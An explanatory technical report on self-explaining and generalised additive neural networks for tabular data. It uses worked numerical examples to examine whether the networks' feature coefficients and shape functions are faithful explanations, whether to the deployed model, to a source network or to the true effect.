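# Self-explaining neural networks and generalised additive neural networks: are their learned feature effects faithful explanations?

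## What does it mean for a neural network to explain itself?

A self-explaining model is one whose output is a sum of readable parts, so the calculation behind a prediction also serves as its explanation. Linear regression has this property. Most neural networks lack it because they mix their inputs in layer after layer, and the calculation can no longer be separated into parts that each belong to one input. Since the 1990s, researchers have designed networks that keep the parts separate, mainly for tabular data such as patient records and loan applications, where each column (a *feature*) means something to the reader.

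A self-explaining neural network (SENN) multiplies each feature by a coefficient, as a linear model does, but computes new coefficients for each input. A generalised additive neural network (GANN) learns one fixed curve for each feature and adds up the curves' values for a given input. Both give a list of feature contributions with each prediction, which their designers present as a faithful explanation. "Faithful" can mean at least three different things, and a network can be faithful in one sense but not the others.

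### A linear model with two features

An invented formula for systolic blood pressure has everything these networks try to preserve:

predicted pressure = 110 + 0.5 × age − 2 × weekly hours of exercise

For a 60-year-old who exercises four hours a week, the formula gives 110 + 30 − 8 = 132. Age contributes +30 and exercise −8, so no further tool is needed to explain the result. In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) attributed the readability of such a model to three properties. Its inputs are measured quantities. Each coefficient determines the size and sign of its feature's contribution. The model simply adds the contributions, so a reader can interpret the exercise term without knowing the age.

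In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) pointed out that no user can follow a linear model's prediction when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to it, even if every weight can be inspected. Contributions also depend on a reference point. The +30 for age compares the patient with someone aged zero. Suppose the average person in the data is 50 and exercises three hours a week, for whom the formula predicts 129. Measured against that person, the patient's contributions become +5 for age and −2 for exercise. The total is 132 in both cases.

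### Letting the coefficients vary, or the lines bend

Many real relations are neither straight nor separate. The standard flexible alternative is the multilayer perceptron, an ordinary neural network in which each unit takes a weighted sum of all its inputs, applies a fixed nonlinear function and passes the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the prediction error. Because its units mix the features, a multilayer perceptron can represent an *interaction*, a part of the output that depends on two or more features jointly and that no sum of single-feature terms can reproduce. Suppose exercise helps older people more:

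predicted pressure = 110 + 0.5 × age − exercise − 0.02 × age × exercise

Four hours of exercise now lower the prediction by 7.2 at age 40 and by 8.8 at age 60. If the prediction were the sum of one term for age and one for exercise, the two drops would be equal.

A SENN handles this by letting the coefficients vary with the input. For the 60-year-old, the exercise coefficient becomes −1 − 0.02 × 60 = −2.2, so exercise contributes −8.8, age contributes +30, and the prediction is 131.2. But we could also assign the joint term to age, which makes the age coefficient 0.5 − 0.02 × 4 = 0.42. Age then contributes +25.2 and exercise only −4, and the total is again 131.2. Both splits describe the same function, but exercise's contribution is more than twice as large in the first. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola recognised this problem, writing that without further constraints such a model is "no more interpretable"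 than any deep network. They therefore add a training penalty that pushes the coefficients to behave like local slopes. They also let the network use *concepts*, a small set of quantities computed from the input, in place of raw features.

A GANN instead keeps one term per feature but allows each term to be nonlinear. One subnetwork takes only age as input, another takes only exercise, and the model's output is the sum of their outputs plus a constant. Each subnetwork learns a curve that statisticians call a *shape function*. The design descends from the generalised additive model of Hastie and Tibshirani, which *Interpretability and Explainability* (Marcinkevičs and Vogt, 2020) describes as an extension of the linear model that keeps its additivity. The exercise curve might fall steeply over the first two hours and then flatten, and it would be the same for every patient. Single-feature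 curves cannot represent the interaction above, so some designs add terms for chosen pairs of features, which a reader can view as heat maps.

A SENN can represent interactions freely, but its coefficients describe only one input at a time. A GANN leaves out most interactions so that a fixed set of plots covers every input. *Neural Additive Experts* (2026) describes one hybrid, a network with several candidate effects for each feature and a gate that weights them according to context.

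Yes-or-no outcomes need one more step, because a probability must lie between zero and one but a sum of contributions can fall outside that range. Classifiers of this kind therefore add contributions on the scale of the *logit*, the logarithm of the odds: logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). *How to Open a Black Box Classifier for Tabular Data* (Walters, Ortega-Martorell and colleagues, 2023) explains that contributions that add on this scale multiply the odds. A contribution of +0.7 roughly doubles the odds, which raises a probability of 20% to about 33% and one of 50% to about 67%. The change in probability therefore depends on the patient's starting probability.

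Researchers usually compare classifiers by AUC, the area under the ROC curve. It is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, two models can have the same AUC even when their features contribute to the scores quite differently.

Papers disagree on whether SENNs and GANNs are different models. *The Partial Response Network* (Lisboa, Ortega-Martorell and colleagues, 2019) calls GANNs self-explaining neural networks, and Walters and colleagues treat the two names as synonyms. A GANN does have the form of a SENN if the height of each curve counts as a concept and every coefficient equals one. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) separates them, placing SENNs under "generalized coefficient"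 methods and additive networks under "additive score" methods. This report also separates them, because the ambiguity over which feature a joint term belongs to affects varying coefficients in a way that it does not affect single-feature curves. Below, SENN means only a network with input-dependent coefficients, and GANN means only a network that sums subnetworks for single features or pairs, regardless of the names used in the original papers.

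### Built in, or computed afterwards

The usual alternative is to train an unrestricted model first and explain it later with a *post-hoc* method. LIME (Ribeiro and colleagues) perturbs an input many times, collects the model's predictions for the perturbed copies, and fits a small linear model to them, giving most weight to the copies nearest the original. SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), gives each feature a Shapley value, which is game theory's measure of a fair share. This value is the change in the model's expected output when that feature's value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known.

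For the linear formula and independent features, SHAP returns +5 for age and −2 for exercise, which are their contributions relative to the average person. "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself," Lundberg and Lee wrote. Explanation is harder with complicated models and correlated features. Shapley values are unique only after someone chooses how the model should treat features whose values are still unknown, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that this choice affects the answer. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. They trained a linear model of five-year mortality on age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using survey data on 25,535 people, and left out body mass index. SHAP values that respect the correlations among features still attributed part of the predictions to body mass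 index, while SHAP values that break those correlations attributed none.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, concluded that no post-hoc explanation can be perfectly faithful. If it were, it would equal the original model, and nobody would need the original. Rudin advised building interpretable models from the start, since their explanations are faithful to what they compute. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, cautioned that a claim of inherent interpretability needs checking like any other. They pointed to attention weights, the numbers by which many language networks weigh parts of a text, which researchers had taken for built-in explanations until later experiments cast doubt on them. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) cites the same episode against the view that design alone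 makes explanations faithful.

The two positions are easier to reconcile for GANNs than for SENNs. A GANN computes its output by adding the terms listed in its explanation, so removing a curve changes the output by exactly that curve's height at the input value. Anyone with the model can confirm this by arithmetic. SHAP values also add up to the prediction, but a multilayer perceptron does not compute its output from them, so replacing a feature with its average can change the output by an amount other than the feature's SHAP value.

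A SENN also computes its output from its terms, but its designers want each coefficient to do more, indicating how the output would change if the feature changed slightly. The coefficients from the two splits of the blood-pressure formula cannot both do this correctly. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many existing tests are based on the assumption that an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same decisions. An unconstrained SENN fails by that standard on a two-feature example, and only experiments can show whether the training penalty fixes the problem.

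### Three claims in one word

Papers on explanation rarely specify what an explanation should be faithful to. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the mathematical definitions in use and found that papers use the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. In the SENN paper, for example, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola assess faithfulness by asking whether relevance scores indicate "true" importance. This sounds like a question about the world, but their test removes features and records how the model's own prediction changes.

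*Faithfulness to the deployed model* means that the explanation correctly states how the model that makes the predictions computes its output. Jacovi and Goldberg adopt a similar definition and distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) uses the term "descriptive accuracy" for how well an interpretation captures what a model has learned, and treats predictive accuracy separately. GANNs are highly faithful in this sense. *Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020) correctly describes the plotted curves of its GANN as "an exact description" of how the network computes a prediction.

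*Agreement with the source network* matters only when someone derives an additive model from another model, as in the partial response network. Lisboa and colleagues train a multilayer perceptron (the source network), split its logit into pieces that depend on one feature, two features and so on, keep a useful subset of the one- and two-feature pieces, rebuild those as a GANN and then train the GANN further. The complete set of pieces reproduces the source network exactly, but the subset may not, and the further training changes the curves again, usually by small amounts according to the paper. The abstract nevertheless calls the result "a fully interpretable representation" of the original network at the level of one- and two-feature effects, while also reporting performance comparable or superior to the original's. On a set of radar measurements, the derived network averaged an AUC of 98.1%,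 against 94.6% for the source network, so the two networks must rank the cases differently.

Even if an explanation model matches the original model's predictions, it may use different features. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica journalists fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same dependence. But race correlates with age and criminal history, so a model can use race to approximate the scores even if COMPAS does not use it.

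*Recovery of the true effect* means that a shape function matches the relation between feature and outcome that generated the data. Inspecting the model cannot establish this. Rudin likewise says that an explanation in this field concerns how a model works, not how the world works.

A small case separates the three claims. Suppose smoking adds 2 to the logit of some disease and carrying a lighter adds nothing, but in the training data every smoker carries a lighter and no non-smoker does. A source network trained on these data happens to add 2 only when both features are present. A designer then fits a GANN with single-feature curves, and a penalty on large weights divides the effect evenly: +1 for smoking, +1 for the lighter. The amounts added to the baseline logit are:

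| Person | True relation | Source network | Deployed GANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither smokes nor carries a lighter | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smokes and carries a lighter | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Smokes, no lighter | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Carries a lighter, does not smoke | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The GANN's explanation is exact in all four rows, so it is faithful to the deployed model. It differs from the source network for anyone who has only one of the two features. It is also wrong about the disease, since it halves the effect of smoking and attributes the rest to the lighter. The training data doesn't reveal either failure, because it contains only the people in the first two rows, where all three columns match, and the AUC is also identical.

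Real data are seldom this extreme, but the pattern is fairly common. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) compared many algorithms for fitting additive models and found that they can learn different or even contradictory models while being equally accurate. Each model's curves show exactly how it makes its predictions, but where two models contradict each other about a feature, at most one can be right about the world. The usual cause, as in the lighter example, is *concurvity*, a dependence among features that allows changes in one curve to be offset by changes in others with little effect on the predictions.

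Which claim matters depends on who is asking. Chen and colleagues showed this in two experiments with opposite results. In the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults and ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value in two ways, one that accounts for correlations between features and one that ignores them. They then set up to ten features to their average values, in ranked order. The ranking that ignores correlations lowered the predicted risk far more, because it credits only features the model uses. A rejected applicant needs to know which features those are, even if the bank's model is wrong about what causes default.

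The second experiment used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a drug response simulated from 40 of 1,000 genes. The model was a lasso, a regression whose penalty on the absolute size of coefficients sets weak ones to exactly zero. This time, the ranking that respects correlations recovered more of the 40 causal genes. The lasso tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, so an explanation that is true to the lasso reflects those arbitrary picks. Using a penalty that lets correlated genes share the weight also helped, because the fitted model itself then spread the credit among them.

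## How does a SENN compute its coefficients, and do they act like coefficients?

A SENN has two parts, one that computes the concepts and one that computes their coefficients, and both take the whole input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola write the prediction as

f(x) = g(θ₁(x)h₁(x), …, θₖ(x)hₖ(x))

where h₁ to hₖ are the concepts, θ₁ to θₖ are the coefficients and g is the function that combines the products. They call such a model self-explaining if it meets five conditions:

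- P1: g is monotone and splits into a sum of separate functions, one for each product.
- P2: g never falls when one of the products rises.
- P3: Around every input there is a neighbourhood in which the coefficients change by at most some constant times the change in the concepts.
- P4: Each concept is something a person can interpret.
- P5: The number of concepts, k, is small.

In all the paper's experiments, g is plain addition, which satisfies P1 and P2. For tabular data, h(x) = x, so each concept is a raw feature and the only network is the one that computes the coefficients.

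Single pixels mean little to a reader, so for images the model has to learn its concepts. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use an autoencoder, in which one network (the encoder) compresses the image into a few numbers and another (the decoder) tries to rebuild the image from them. These numbers serve as the concepts. Training the autoencoder to rebuild the image keeps them informative, and a sparsity constraint discourages overlap between them. To give each concept a meaning, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola display the training images that activate it most. On handwritten digits, one concept responded to the diagonal strokes common in sevens, and another to stylised twos.

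Training minimises a sum of three terms:

prediction error + λ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x)‖ + ξ × reconstruction error

The middle term is the penalty on the coefficients. ∇f(x) lists the model's slopes, the rates at which its output changes when each input changes slightly. Jₕ(x) is a table of the concepts' own slopes, so θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x) gives the slopes the model would have if its coefficients were constants. The penalty is the distance between these two sets of slopes. When the concepts are the raw features, the penalty reduces to ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)‖, the distance between the model's slopes and its coefficients. The numbers λ and ξ set the weight of each term.

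### One function, many coefficients

The blood-pressure formula with an interaction could be split in two equally valid ways. The product f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ makes it easier to see how far the five conditions and the penalty determine the split. At the input (2, 3), the output is 6 and the slopes are 3 for x₁ and 2 for x₂.

| Coefficient functions | Coefficients at (2, 3) | Contributions | Penalty |
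|---|---|---|---|
| θ = (x₂, 0) | 3 and 0 | 6 and 0 | 2 |
| θ = (0, x₁) | 0 and 2 | 0 and 6 | 3 |
| θ = (x₂/2, x₁/2) | 1.5 and 1 | 3 and 3 | about 1.8 |

All three rows describe the same function at every input, so data on predictions cannot distinguish them. All three also meet the five conditions. P3's constant can be as large as necessary and can differ from place to place, so with raw features, any smooth coefficient function satisfies P3.

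That leaves the penalty, which is lowest for the even split among those compared so far. No split of this function can bring the penalty to zero at (2, 3), because coefficients equal to both slopes would contribute 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12, twice the output. The lowest possible penalty there is about 1.66, with coefficients of roughly 2.08 and 0.62 and contributions of 4.15 and 1.85. If training kept the function fixed and minimised the penalty perfectly, it would therefore arrive at a single set of coefficients.

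However, the answer depends on the units. Suppose someone records x₂ in a unit one tenth the size, so that 3 becomes 30 and the function becomes x₁x₂/10. The case is the same, but the split with the lowest penalty now gives x₁ a contribution of 5.97 and x₂ only 0.03. Designers usually standardise each feature to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola do for most of their tabular data. The split then no longer depends on the choice of unit, but it does depend on how widely each feature varies in the sample.

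### Contribution, coefficient and slope

A second problem appears even with a single feature, where there is no joint term to divide. Let θ(x) = x, so that f(x) = x². At x = 3 the contribution is 9 and the coefficient is 3, but the slope is 6.

The contribution is the amount that the feature adds to this prediction, compared with a feature value of zero. The slope gives the approximate effect of a small change. If x rises from 3 to 3.1, the output rises by 0.61, close to 6 × 0.1. Using the coefficient instead would give a rise of only 0.3, because the coefficient is the average slope between 0 and 3, which is half the slope at 3. In a linear model the average slope and the local slope are the same, so there is no need to distinguish them.

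Even if a coefficient varies smoothly, a small change in it matters when the feature it multiplies is large. Richman and Wüthrich (2021), in *LocalGLMnet*, propose a network of the form β₀ + β(x)ᵀx, a SENN with raw features and a constant offset. They concede that a model typically stops being linear once its coefficients depend on the features, but argue that if the dependence is smooth, the coefficients are roughly constant in a small neighbourhood, so the model acts there as a local linear model. But in the example of x², when x rises from 3 to 3.1, the coefficient does too. With the coefficient fixed at 3, the output would rise by 0.3. The extra 0.1 in the coefficient, multiplied by the feature value of 3.1, adds another 0.31.

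The general rule follows from differentiating a product. With raw features and no offset,

∂f/∂xⱼ = θⱼ(x) + Σᵢ xᵢ ∂θᵢ/∂xⱼ

The slope is the coefficient plus the effect of xⱼ on all the coefficients, each multiplied by its own feature. The penalty measures exactly this second part. If J_θ(x) is the table of the coefficients' slopes, then

‖∇f(x) − θ(x)‖ = ‖J_θ(x)ᵀx‖

Now suppose training brought the penalty to zero everywhere. The coefficients would equal the slopes, so f(x) = θ(x)ᵀx would become f(x) = ∇f(x)ᵀx. Take any input x, multiply all its features by a positive number t, and consider the ratio f(tx)/t. Its derivative with respect to t is

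[∇f(tx)ᵀ(tx) − f(tx)] / t² = 0

so the ratio never changes, and f(tx) = t f(x). Mathematicians call such a function homogeneous of degree one. If f is also smooth at the origin, then letting t shrink to zero turns f(tx)/t into ∇f(0)ᵀx. Since the ratio equals f(x) for every t, f(x) = ∇f(0)ᵀx, which is an ordinary linear model with constant coefficients.

A smooth SENN on raw features, without an offset, therefore can't have zero penalty and learn anything nonlinear. With standardised data, the origin is the average case, so a zero penalty would mean that doubling every deviation from the average always doubles the output. That would rule out a benefit of exercise that flattens after two hours, or a risk that is high at both extremes of weight. The exceptions have a kink at the origin. For example, f(x) = |x| has zero penalty on both sides of zero, with a coefficient of −1 below zero and +1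 above it.

There are two ways around this result, and both move the nonlinearity elsewhere. One is to add an offset that varies with the input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola omit the offset from their formula, and a constant offset would only shift the output. We can write x² as 2x · x − x², with coefficient 2x and offset −x². At x = 3 the coefficient is 6, which is the correct slope. But the contribution is now 18, and an offset of −9 that belongs to no feature brings the total back to 9. Such an offset can give any smooth function a zero penalty.

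The other way is through the concepts. For a general h, the penalty equals ‖J_θ(x)ᵀh(x)‖, which is zero whenever the coefficients are constant, however nonlinear the concepts are. If the model uses x² as its concept, the coefficient is 1 and the problem disappears. A GANN written as a SENN has zero penalty for the same reason, since its coefficients all equal one. In the extreme case, though, a network could learn a single concept that is already the whole prediction. Only the reconstruction error and the requirement that concepts be interpretable discourage this. On handwritten digits, raising λ from 0 to 1 lowered SENN's accuracy only from 99.11% to 98.7%, perhaps partly because the encoder could learn some of the nonlinearity.

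For tabular data with raw features and a constant offset, neither option is available, and the penalty has to remain a soft constraint. Training can reduce it by redistributing the coefficients of a given function or by making the function closer to linear, which usually reduces accuracy when the real relation is curved. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe λ as controlling a trade-off between performance and stability. A trained SENN falls between an unrestricted network and a linear model, and its coefficients fall between arbitrary and correct. Anyone with the model can easily measure the error at an input by calculating ∇f(x) and comparing it with θ(x).

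### Networks that generate a linear model for each input

Several later designs keep the varying coefficients but drop the learned concepts. In *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data*, Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka train a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the parameters of another model. For each input, it produces the weights and intercept of a linear model, which then makes the prediction. Their loss includes a lasso penalty on the generated weights but no term that pushes the weights to match the slopes of the prediction with respect to the features.

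In a SENN, a feature's contribution is its weight times its value. This equals the change in the output from setting the feature to zero while holding the generated weights fixed, but in the network, setting a feature to zero can change the weights too. Suppose the network has learned the function x₁x₂ with weights θ = (0, x₁). At (2, 3), the contribution of x₁ is 0, but setting x₁ to 0 changes the output from 6 to 0 because the weight on x₂ also becomes 0.

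Kadra and colleagues expect similar inputs to receive similar linear models because one network generates them all. On a toy dataset of two interlocking half-moons, their network classified every point correctly. They then applied the linear model generated for each point to that point's neighbours. These models correctly classified 84% of the ten nearest neighbours from each class and 77% of the nearest 200. The generated models therefore carry over to nearby points to some extent, but the test checks only which side of a line the neighbours fall on, so it provides little evidence about individual weights.

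Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks*, showed that the weights can be badly wrong. Their first example is the linear relation y = x₁ + 3x₂. At (2, 4) the output is 14, which a network could produce with weights of 7 and 0 instead of 1 and 3. They argue that the lasso penalty encourages this kind of collapse. The penalty would favour weights of 0 and 3.5 over the true ones, because it is lowest when only the largest input has a nonzero weight. It wouldn't favour 7 and 0, since 7 + 0 is more than 1 + 3.

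The same arithmetic explains their experiment. Hammer and colleagues generated 2,000 training cases from y = 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ plus a little noise, trained the hypernetwork design, and inspected the weights at one arbitrarily chosen test point where both features were close to zero:

| | True relation | Original network | With the new penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.968 | 0.593 | 0.968 |
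| Effect of x₁ | 0.667 | −0.005 | 0.656 |
| Effect of x₂ | 0.905 | 0.009 | 0.913 |
| Test error of the model | 0.0100 | 0.0115 | 0.0118 |

The original network predicted almost as well as the noise allows, but its weights implied that neither feature had any effect. The intercept multiplies a constant 1, which was larger than either feature at this point, so putting the prediction into the intercept kept the weights small. The penalised total was about 0.6 for the collapsed solution and about 2.5 for the true one.

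Hammer and colleagues considered penalising the difference between weights and slopes, which for raw features is SENN's penalty apart from squaring. They rejected this because training would have to differentiate a derivative, which takes much more memory and time, and because the slope at a single point of a flexible network can be mostly noise. Their replacement creates artificial points between a training case and its neighbours, predicts each one with the linear model generated for the original case, and penalises the squared difference from the network's own prediction there. In the experiment above, this brought the weights close to the true slopes with almost no loss of accuracy. On seven real datasets, the average AUC rose from 0.808 to 0.818, although AUC fell on two of them.

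The homogeneity result doesn't apply here because the intercept varies with the input. The "true" intercept in the table is 1 − x₁x₂, which makes the tangent plane equal the function at the input. The weights can then be good slopes, but part of the interaction is in the intercept and isn't attributed to any feature. Hammer and colleagues leave open how to share interactions fairly among the weights.

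*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) introduced TICL³, a more recent predictor that fits its linear models instead of generating them. It starts from a tabular foundation model, a pretrained network that uses labelled example rows to predict the labels of new rows without further training. TICL³ fits one linear model to the foundation model's predictions over the whole dataset. For each new case, it finds the 400 training rows that the foundation model represents most similarly, fits a second linear model to the remaining errors on those rows, and adds the two sets of coefficients. Across four groups of classification benchmarks, its accuracy was 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points below the foundation model's.

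The contributions add up exactly to the linear score for each class. But Eisenberg and colleagues point out that the contributions don't describe how the features affected the choice of neighbours or the fitted coefficients, so a feature with a zero coefficient can still influence the prediction. The most extreme example is a faster variant that blends linear models fitted in advance. In 43.8% of the real cases they checked, every coefficient for the predicted class was zero. The explanation still matched the score exactly but showed no feature effects, because the prediction depended on the features only through the blending weights and intercepts.

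### Restricting what a coefficient can depend on

The trouble in all these models comes from features that act twice, once by being multiplied and once by changing the coefficients. Thompson, Dezfouli and Kohn (2023), in *The Contextual Lasso*, prevent this by dividing the features into two groups before training. *Contextual* features z go into a neural network that outputs the coefficients. *Explanatory* features x are multiplied by them:

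f(x, z) = Σⱼ xⱼβⱼ(z)

Since β doesn't depend on x, the slope for xⱼ is exactly βⱼ(z). The coefficients are unique as long as x varies freely in each context, because a linear function has only one set of coefficients. In a model of Beijing house prices, with longitude and latitude as context, the coefficient for a higher floor is negative in the inner city, where older buildings tend to have no lifts, and mostly zero further out. A model of a home's energy use, with the time and date as context, used an average of only 2.8 of 25 sensor and weather readings per prediction and had a lower error than an ordinary deep network.

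Thompson and colleagues call models without such a division "difficult to interpret". Their design avoids the ambiguity because a person chooses the division in advance. For x₁x₂, treating x₂ as context selects the first split in the table above and leaves x₂ without a contribution of its own. That is sensible for a location or a date, but less helpful if the reader wants to know the effect of every feature.

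NIMO, short for nonlinear interpretable model, doesn't need two groups. Xu, Negri and Roth (2025), in *NIMO*, give each feature a fixed linear coefficient and multiply it by an adjustment that depends on all the other features:

f(x) = β₀ + Σⱼ xⱼβⱼ(1 + gⱼ(x₋ⱼ)), with gⱼ(0) = 0

Here x₋ⱼ is the input without feature j, and gⱼ is the output of a neural network. In practice one network computes gⱼ for every feature. It receives a code for j and the input with feature j set to zero. The model subtracts the network's output for an all-zero input to enforce gⱼ(0) = 0. The features are standardised, so zero is the mean of each. During training, a formula gives the best β for the current network, and gradient descent adjusts only the network and the strength of the lasso-type penalty on each coefficient.

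Differentiating the formula gives the slope for feature j, which statisticians call its marginal effect:

∂f/∂xⱼ = βⱼ(1 + gⱼ(x₋ⱼ)) + Σ_{i≠j} xᵢβᵢ ∂gᵢ(x₋ᵢ)/∂xⱼ

At the mean, every feature is zero. The first part becomes βⱼ because gⱼ(0) = 0, and the sum is zero because each of its terms is multiplied by some xᵢ, which is zero. The marginal effect at the mean is therefore βⱼ.

In any smooth SENN with raw features and a constant offset, not just NIMO, the gap between slope and coefficient is J_θ(x)ᵀx. This gap is zero at x = 0, the average case, so the coefficients there are always correct slopes. NIMO stores each of these slopes as an explicit parameter, βⱼ, which the lasso-type penalty can set to zero. Because NIMO also keeps xⱼ out of its own adjustment, f is a straight line in xⱼ with slope βⱼ when all other features stay at their means.

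Away from the mean, βⱼ can be a poor guide. Xu and colleagues test NIMO on data generated from

y = 3x₁(1 + tanh(10x₂)) − 3x₂(1 + sin(−2x₁))

plus noise, where each feature ranges from −2 to 2, and the model recovers the coefficients 3 and −3. Now keep x₁ at 0 and move x₂. At x₂ = 0.5 the slope for x₁ is about 9, and at x₂ = −0.5 it is about −3, so a modest change in one feature reverses the effect of the other. NIMO also reports a local coefficient, βⱼ(1 + gⱼ(x₋ⱼ)), for each input. At these two points a perfectly fitted model would report about 6 and about 0, and neither is the slope, because x₁ also changes the adjustment for x₂.

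As in TICL³, a feature with a zero coefficient can still affect the output. For example, NIMO can represent f = x₁(0.1 + x₂) with β₁ = 0.1, g₁ = 10x₂ and β₂ = 0. Here x₂ determines whether x₁ raises or lowers the output, even though its own coefficient is zero. Xu and colleagues partly address this with a second penalty that removes unneeded features from the adjustment network, so a reader can check which features the network still uses. They also compare the ranking of features by coefficient with the ranking by SHAP on the same model. The two rankings were identical for ten features in a diabetes dataset, but for Boston house prices, access to highways ranked first by coefficient and fifth by SHAP.

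NIMO's fixed coefficients are unique because they are slopes of f at a specific point, but its local contributions are not. For example, the function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ has β₁ = β₂ = 1, and the product x₁x₂ can go into either feature's adjustment. At (2, 3), where the output is 11, the contributions of x₁ and x₂ are 8 and 3 if the product goes to x₁, and 2 and 9 if it goes to x₂. With two features, only multiples of x₁x₂ can move between the terms, which is much less freedom than in an unconstrained SENN.

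With this design, no feature can have a curved effect of its own. Xu and colleagues demonstrate this with y = x₁² + x₂² + x₃² plus noise. NIMO's test error was 5.34, no better than that of a lasso regression, and the model learned little more than a constant. When they added squares and products of the features as extra columns, the error fell to 1.01, about the level of the noise. But x₁ then appears in several columns, and nobody can change x₁ while holding x₁² fixed. Even with x₂ and x₃ at zero, the effect of x₁ depends on the coefficients of both x₁ and x₁², and a reader has to draw the curve to see it.

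## How does an additive network learn a curve for each feature?

NIMO can bend the effect of a single feature only if someone adds extra columns to the data. A GANN has the bend built in, because each feature's subnetwork computes a curve. For K features the model is

g(expected outcome) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_K(x_K)

where f₁ to f_K are the subnetworks and β₀ is a constant, the intercept. For a numerical outcome g leaves its input unchanged, and for a yes-or-no outcome it is the logit.

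The formula is the generalised additive model, whose curves statisticians traditionally fitted with splines, which are polynomial pieces joined smoothly. In 1994 Warren Sarle presented the model as a neural network in a paper for users of the statistics software SAS. A year later, in *Designing Neural Networks from Statistical Models*, Ciampi and Lechevallier fitted an ordinary additive model to the records of 189 mothers, set an additive network's starting weights to reproduce it exactly, and trained the network further to predict low birth weight. This network fitted the data more closely than the same network trained from any of five random starts.

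Potts (1999), in *Generalized Additive Neural Networks*, turned the idea into a step-by-step procedure. Each feature starts with a straight-line term and one hidden unit, which together have four weights. After fitting, the analyst compares each curve with the part of the outcome that the other curves leave unexplained, then removes hidden units where a straight line would be enough and adds them where the curve looks too stiff. Doing this by hand was slow, and two analysts could reach different models. By 2011, a search algorithm could instead try combinations of subnetwork sizes and score each on its fit, with a penalty for every extra weight.

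In their neural additive model, Agarwal and colleagues give every feature a large subnetwork, for example one with three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units, rather than looking for the smallest adequate network. Penalties during training keep the curves from fitting noise. Ordinary hidden units tend to smooth over sudden jumps, so Agarwal and colleagues also designed a unit that multiplies its input by e^w instead of w. With this unit, a weight of 4 produces a slope of about 55. On intensive-care records, these units gave much more jagged curves than ordinary units did. The accuracy was about the same, so it gave no reason to believe one set of curves over the other.

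### One prediction, step by step

Take an invented classifier for high blood pressure with two tiny subnetworks. Their hidden units are of the commonest type, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise:

age output = 0.04 × max(0, age − 40)

exercise output = 0.5 × max(0, 2 − hours) + 0.1 × max(0, 6 − hours)

Each unit adds one bend to its feature's curve. The exercise curve falls by 0.6 per hour up to two hours a week, by 0.1 per hour between two and six hours, and is flat afterwards. For a 60-year-old who exercises four hours a week, the age subnetwork outputs 0.04 × 20 = 0.8 and the exercise subnetwork outputs 0 + 0.2 = 0.2. Adding these to the intercept of −1.6 gives a logit of −0.6, which the sigmoid function converts into a probability of 1 / (1 + e^0.6) ≈ 0.354.

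The height of a curve at a single point can't be interpreted on its own yet. If we add 5 to the whole age curve and subtract 5 from the whole exercise curve, no prediction changes, but age now seems to contribute 5.8 instead of 0.8. Such a shift doesn't change the differences between points on the same curve, so going from age 60 to 70 still adds 0.4 to the logit.

Designers fix each curve's height by *centring* it, which means subtracting its average over the training data and adding that average to the intercept. If the averages are 0.5 for age and 0.6 for exercise, the intercept rises by 1.1.

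| | Before centring | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −1.6 | −0.5 |
| Age, 60 years | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Exercise, 4 hours | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Logit | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Probability | 35% | 35% |

The +0.3 is now the difference between this patient's age term and the average age term in the training data, so it depends on who is in those data. Centring the same network on an older group, with an average age output of 0.9, would change the contribution of being 60 to −0.1 but leave the patient's probability at 35%.

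Agarwal and colleagues add that a reader can delete a centred curve without biasing the predictions. This is exactly true for numerical outcomes, because the average prediction does not change. In a classifier, the average logit does not change, but the average probability can. Suppose two patients have logits of 0 and −4, which correspond to probabilities of 50% and 2%. If deleting a centred curve moves both logits to −2, the average logit is still −2, but the average probability falls from 26% to 12%.

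### Training the subnetworks together or in turn

Gradient descent trains all the subnetworks of a neural additive model at once. Suppose the patient above does have high blood pressure. With the usual loss for classifiers, the error signal is the predicted probability minus the outcome, 0.354 − 1 = −0.646. Both subnetworks receive this number, and each changes its weights to raise its output. The unit max(0, 6 − hours) is active for this patient, who exercises four hours, so its weight rises and the exercise curve becomes steeper everywhere below six hours. The unit max(0, 2 − hours) is at zero, so its weight doesn't change and the bend at two hours keeps its size.

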